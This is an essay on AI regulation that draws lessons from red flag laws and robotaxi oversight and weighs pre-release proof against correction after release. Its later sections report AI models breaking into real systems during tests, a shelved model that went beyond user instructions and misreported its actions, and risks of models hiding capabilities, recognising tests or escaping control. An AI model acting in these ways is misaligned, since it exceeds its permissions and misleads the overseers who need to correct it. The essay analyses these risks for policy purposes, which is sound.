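In *Can AI Regulation Really Make Us Safe(r)?* (2024), published by the American think tank AEI, Bronwyn Howell recalls the laws that made a man with a red flag walk in front of early motor cars, limiting the cars to walking pace. Howell argues that people often treat a danger they do not understand as a familiar one for which they have a remedy. Lawmakers knew about runaway horses, so they slowed the car down and warned people that it was coming, although a trained driver could control a car better than anyone could control a frightened horse. The rule delayed the benefits of faster travel, and Howell thinks it also gave bystanders a false sense of security, because they did not learn to look after themselves around fast vehicles. Regulators may be repeating the mistake with AI when they use risk-management methods that assume known consequences and measurable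 risks.

Britain passed its red flag law in 1865, about twenty years before Karl Benz built his first car. Parliament was regulating steam engines that hauled farm machinery, weighed up to 14 tons and could fill a country lane. They frightened horses and had already killed people. Requiring someone to walk ahead, warn riders and help lead their horses past was a reasonable precaution, though a few members of Parliament already thought the 2 mph limit in towns was too low.

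The serious mistake came later, when light petrol cars arrived and the law treated them like 14-ton engines. Parliament had dropped the flag in 1878 but still required someone to walk ahead, and it kept the speed limits. It didn't exempt vehicles under three tons until 1896, when it let them travel at up to 14 mph. These rules held back British motoring for about a decade, or longer if looser rules would have led inventors to build light steam carriages sooner. France and Germany took the lead in that time, although Britain was making more cars than either by the mid-1930s.

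Parliament understood the danger it saw in 1865, but its definition was broad enough to cover a very different machine, and it was slow to change the law. This is a better argument for giving early rules an expiry date than for having no early rules.

Early rules can also be too lax, or become so over time. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered models that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and over $100 million to train. Analysts at the Center for a New American Security projected that the cost of training such a model would fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million in 2029, at which point the bill would no longer have covered it. The first American steamboat safety law, passed in 1838, was weak from the start. It required inspectors to make sure that boilers were safe but did not define "safe", and boilers kept exploding. Congress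 added detailed standards in 1852 and a national inspection service in 1871.

### How many lives did delay cost?

Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer argue in R Street Institute's *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI* that delaying a technology can also do harm. In 2017 Congress considered two bills that would have created a federal framework for automated cars and overridden some state rules. Unions, trial lawyers, insurers and safety groups objected, some warning that the public would become "crash test dummies", and neither bill became law. More than 278,000 people died on American roads from 2018 to 2024. Frazier and Thierer accept that the opponents are not to blame for all of those deaths, but believe introducing automated cars sooner would have saved many lives. They want Congress to learn from this and stop states from regulating how developers train, test and launch leading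 AI models.

The number of lives lost to the delay depends on how much driving the cars could have taken over. Suppose *D* people would have died without automated cars. If the cars replace a share *s* of all driving and cut deaths per mile by a fraction *r*, they save *D* × *s* × *r* lives, assuming they replace driving of average danger. If they had done 1 percent of American driving in those seven years, with 80 percent fewer deaths per mile, they would have saved about 2,200 people. But 1 percent is roughly 33 billion miles a year, more than a hundred times what Waymo's fleet drives now. At Waymo's present mileage, by the same calculation, they would have saved fewer than 20 people over the seven years.

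The technology was much less ready in 2018 than it is today. An Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg that March, and when Waymo began charging the public for rides in December, its cars still had safety drivers. Federal law did not hold Waymo back. Its cars have steering wheels and pedals, so they needed no exemption from federal standards, and Arizona allowed them to operate without a human driver. The bills would mainly have helped companies whose vehicles lacked those controls or that wanted to enter states with stricter rules.

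The argument is more convincing about the future. Waymo's cars now injure far fewer people per mile than human drivers do, so a city that keeps them out for another year probably accepts some avoidable injuries. Frazier and Thierer add that cars improve with experience, so an early start might have produced better cars as well as more of them. But an early failure can also cause delay. Cruise never resumed its driverless service after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and China stopped issuing permits to the whole industry after Baidu's cars blocked roads in Wuhan.

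Frazier and Thierer want "real-world results, not speculative fears" to decide policy. That is reasonable when results exist, but regulation helped to produce the robotaxi results, since independent researchers relied on crash reports that NHTSA requires. Results are also easier to weigh for cars than for AI. Robotaxis cause some injuries and prevent others, so a government can subtract one number from the other. An AI model may save a thousand firms money on bookkeeping while making a cyberattack slightly more likely, and there is no common measure, like the number of injuries, for comparing those effects.

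### When correction comes too late

A regulator who waits for failures before acting must accept all the harm that occurs until a correction takes effect. If each failure does harm *h*, people recognise the fault after *k* failures, and correcting it takes another *T* months with *λ* failures a month, the total harm is about *h*(*k* + *λT*).

Suppose an agent has a fault that costs a customer $50,000 each time it causes a failure. After ten failures, the developer recognizes that they share a cause, then takes half a month to correct it. At 20 failures a month, ten more occur in that time, bringing the total cost to $1 million. If the agent saves its customers $5 million a month, holding it back for a month of extra tests would have cost more than the fault did. But if a single failure could do $100 billion of damage, a fast correction hardly helps, because at least one failure has to occur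 before the developer can recognize the fault (*k* is at least one).

On the roads, *h* is usually small. About 100 people die in American traffic each day, nearly all in separate crashes, so others can study the crashes and change the cars. California's SB 53 sets its threshold for catastrophe at 50 deaths or serious injuries in one incident, about half that daily toll. Some AI researchers fear much worse, such as a model that helps someone start a pandemic, or one that takes control of so many computers that nobody can switch it off. After a failure like that, there may be no regulator left to order a recall.

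One objection to requiring proof first is that people can imagine a catastrophe from any technology, and demanding disproof of each one would have kept out many useful inventions. This is a good answer to a fear with no known mechanism, but a weaker one once models have shown some of the necessary abilities. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. The models were taking cybersecurity tests and had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them to the internet. The four intrusions were far from catastrophic, and human error allowed them, but they show that models can break into real systems and that testing a model before release can itself cause harm.

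Much of the remaining disagreement is about probability. A 1 in 10,000 chance of losing $100 billion is an expected loss of $10 million, enough to justify delaying the agent in the example by two months. A one in a million chance is an expected loss of only $100,000. Nobody can measure probabilities that small by watching for failures, so people rely on their judgment of how AI models work and how fast they will improve. Many would also refuse to treat human extinction as only a very large financial loss.

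### What proof could mean

*Designing a Regulatory Check on Autonomous Vehicles*, in The Regulatory Review, sets out the legal scholar Amin Yacoub's case for Congress to let NHTSA review every new vehicle technology before it goes on sale, as the Food and Drug Administration reviews medicines. Nearly 400 crashes involving partially automated cars were reported between July 2021 and May 2022, six of them fatal, and no federal regulator had reviewed the technology in advance. Yacoub answers the objection that such technology is less certain to do harm than a faulty medicine by arguing that not knowing the risk is a reason to examine it. Review might also benefit carmakers, since they lose sales and loyal customers when they recall vehicles.

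Without the number of miles driven, a crash count can't show that these cars were worse than others. The comparison with medicines also has limits, because a drug company sells the same substance it tested, while a carmaker may change its software every few weeks. No company could have driven enough miles before launch to prove a low death rate, so in practice proof has to mean a reasoned case, backed by evidence, that someone outside the company has examined. Yacoub's own example allows the amount of evidence to vary, since the drug agency can authorise a treatment faster in an emergency.

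The warning about crash test dummies was partly about consent. Pedestrians never agreed to share the road with human drivers either, so their lack of consent cannot justify keeping out a safer car. Consent matters more when a new technology moves the risk to different people. A firm that uses an AI bookkeeper accepts a risk to its own accounts, but most victims of an AI-assisted epidemic would have had no say in whether the model was used. Since nobody can ask them all, the closest substitute for their consent is a decision by accountable officials who publish their reasons.

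### Zoox asked and Tesla did not

Road law uses both approaches, sometimes on the same car. An American carmaker certifies its own brakes, but cannot sell the car until the Environmental Protection Agency certifies that it meets emissions limits. European authorities can still require corrections after approving a design. Approval in advance is also fallible, since American and European regulators approved Volkswagen diesels that were rigged to cheat on emissions tests.

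Zoox's exemption combines the two approaches. On 29 July 2026 NHTSA allowed the company to deploy up to 2,500 vehicles without human controls in each of the next two years, according to Claims Journal's *Amazon's Zoox Wins First US Approval for Paid Robotaxis Without Human Controls* (2026). The agency first determined that the vehicle was as safe as one that met the waived standards. Zoox may not sell the vehicles, must publish maps of where they operate, and must report crashes and inappropriate stops. NHTSA will adjust the conditions based on how the vehicles behave and can withdraw the exemption.

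NHTSA required proof first for the missing controls but will judge the driving largely by watching it. Jonathan Morrison, the head of the agency, said that the vehicle's systems exceeded what a compliant vehicle must achieve, but that the agency still wanted to make sure the driving software "will operate appropriately". Earlier that month, Zoox had to recall its entire fleet of 105 vehicles because the software might not detect heavy smoke.

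Tesla put its Cybercab into service five weeks later without an exemption. *Tesla Officially Launches Cybercab And Is Immediately Hit With NHTSA Safety Probe* (DaSilva, 2026) reports that Tesla insists federal rules about manual controls do not apply to the car. NHTSA's plans suggest that they do. The agency has started work on eight new rules, including ones on brake pedals and mirrors, and it would have less reason to remove the pedal requirement for cars without drivers if the requirement did not apply to them. NHTSA says the existing standards stay in force until it finishes, according to Xinhua's *U.S. regulator opens probe into Tesla Cybercab self-certification* (2026).

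NHTSA is auditing how Tesla reached its certification, so none of this shows that the Cybercab is more dangerous than Zoox's vehicle. Zoox spent years seeking approval and accepted a limit on its fleet, while Tesla has told NHTSA that it plans to add vehicles and locations gradually. If the agency acts only once Cybercabs are common, or never acts, the next company will have little reason to ask permission.

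### AI developers as their own examiners

AI developers mostly certify their own models. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but cancelled after its researchers raised safety concerns during internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) reports that the model could go beyond a user's instructions and then fail to describe accurately what it had done. OpenAI confirmed the decision, and Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026) quotes its explanation.

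Supporters of self-certification can fairly count this as a success. OpenAI found the faults before its customers did and cancelled a planned launch. Correction after release also works poorly for a model that misreports its actions, because users would need to see more failures to notice a pattern. The delay was short, since GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. If customers wait only a few weeks for a better model when a bad one is stopped, the argument from delay is weaker for models than for robotaxis.

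But OpenAI chose the standard, ran the tests and decided what the results meant. A developer that badly needed the revenue could have released the model after seeing similar results, and no American law would clearly have stopped it.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) goes further and sets out an argument that outsiders can examine, much like the safety case that California requires from robotaxi companies. Part of the argument concerns misalignment, in which a model's aims conflict with what its developers want. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that it would very likely have noticed severe, pervasive misalignment. It assesses irreversible threats separately from reversible ones. It also lists ways it could be wrong. For example, models may recognise tests more often than it believes, or their abilities may change suddenly as they grow.

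METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on Anthropic's safeguards or training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". A slow car with poor brakes may be safe until somebody fits a faster engine, and Anthropic's models are likely to become more capable.

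The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, but it redacted nothing, and METR's conclusions did not change. A European authority can refuse to let a carmaker sell a design, whereas METR can only publish its doubts.

METR has also reviewed Anthropic's case on a different danger, that models might speed up research in harmful ways. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. With much more access to private information, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Both can be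 true, because an early warning should come before serious danger. But the second review appeared in November, almost four months after the date it assessed, and such a delay in confirming a warning leaves less time to act on it.

Requiring proof before release would also fail to address the danger from models used inside the company that develops them. Anthropic considers catastrophic harm less likely from customers' use of its models than from use inside the company. A prototype car on a private track endangers few people, but a developer's staff may give a new model access to important code and computers long before customers see it. Cancelling the release of GPT-6.1 Astra protected OpenAI's customers but did not in itself restrict how OpenAI used the model.

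### Which failures suit which approach

The choice depends on how much harm one failure can do, whether anyone can undo it, and how long it takes people to notice.

| Failure | Worst likely harm | Can people undo it? | Time to notice | Suitable approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot starts flattering its users | Mild for most, serious for a few | Mostly | Days | Correct after release |
| Agent deletes a customer's records | One company's data | If a backup survives | Hours | Correct after release, with limits on deletion from the start |
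| Model misapplies a tax rule | Small per return, large in total | Yes, at a cost | Months | Release with random checks |
| Robotaxi enters closed lanes | Several deaths | No | Days or weeks | Proof before each expansion of the service |
| Accountants lose the skill to spot errors | Large but gradual | Slowly | Years | Measure skills before and after adoption |
| Model helps someone make a biological weapon | Thousands of deaths or more | No | Perhaps only after an attack | Proof before release |
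| Model hides its aims and escapes control | Possibly everyone | No | Perhaps too late | Proof before giving it powerful access, even inside the company |

Even modest failures can be unsuitable for correction afterwards if they are detected slowly. Anthropic first looked for its models' intrusions in about 141,000 transcripts and found three. It discovered a fourth in August, seven months after it happened, in transcripts that the first search had missed. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. Anthropic could look back because it had kept the records, and a developer without them might never have found the intrusions. Howell mentions carbon dioxide from cars as an extreme case of slow detection. Each car emits a tiny share, and governments took most of a century to respond, so waiting for visible harm failed, as the red flag had.

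Releasing a technology in stages limits the number of failures, but not how bad the worst one can be. A hundred robotaxis can do only limited damage, but if a model can help make a weapon, even one of its hundred users could use it to do so. A single thief who copies the weights could also give everyone access.

For the last two rows, a developer can supply proof in two main ways. The easier way is to show that the model lacks the dangerous ability, although a model might conceal what it can do. Once a model has the ability, the developer has to show that its safeguards or the model's aims are good enough, and METR's review suggests that Anthropic could not do this with confidence in 2026. A strict rule would then forbid the most capable models until somebody invents better methods, and nobody can say how long that would take. The argument from delay is most serious here, particularly if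 the same models could speed up medical research. A legislature could reduce the harm from delay by applying the rule only to the dangerous abilities, publishing the evidence that would satisfy it, and setting a date on which the rule lapses unless lawmakers renew it.
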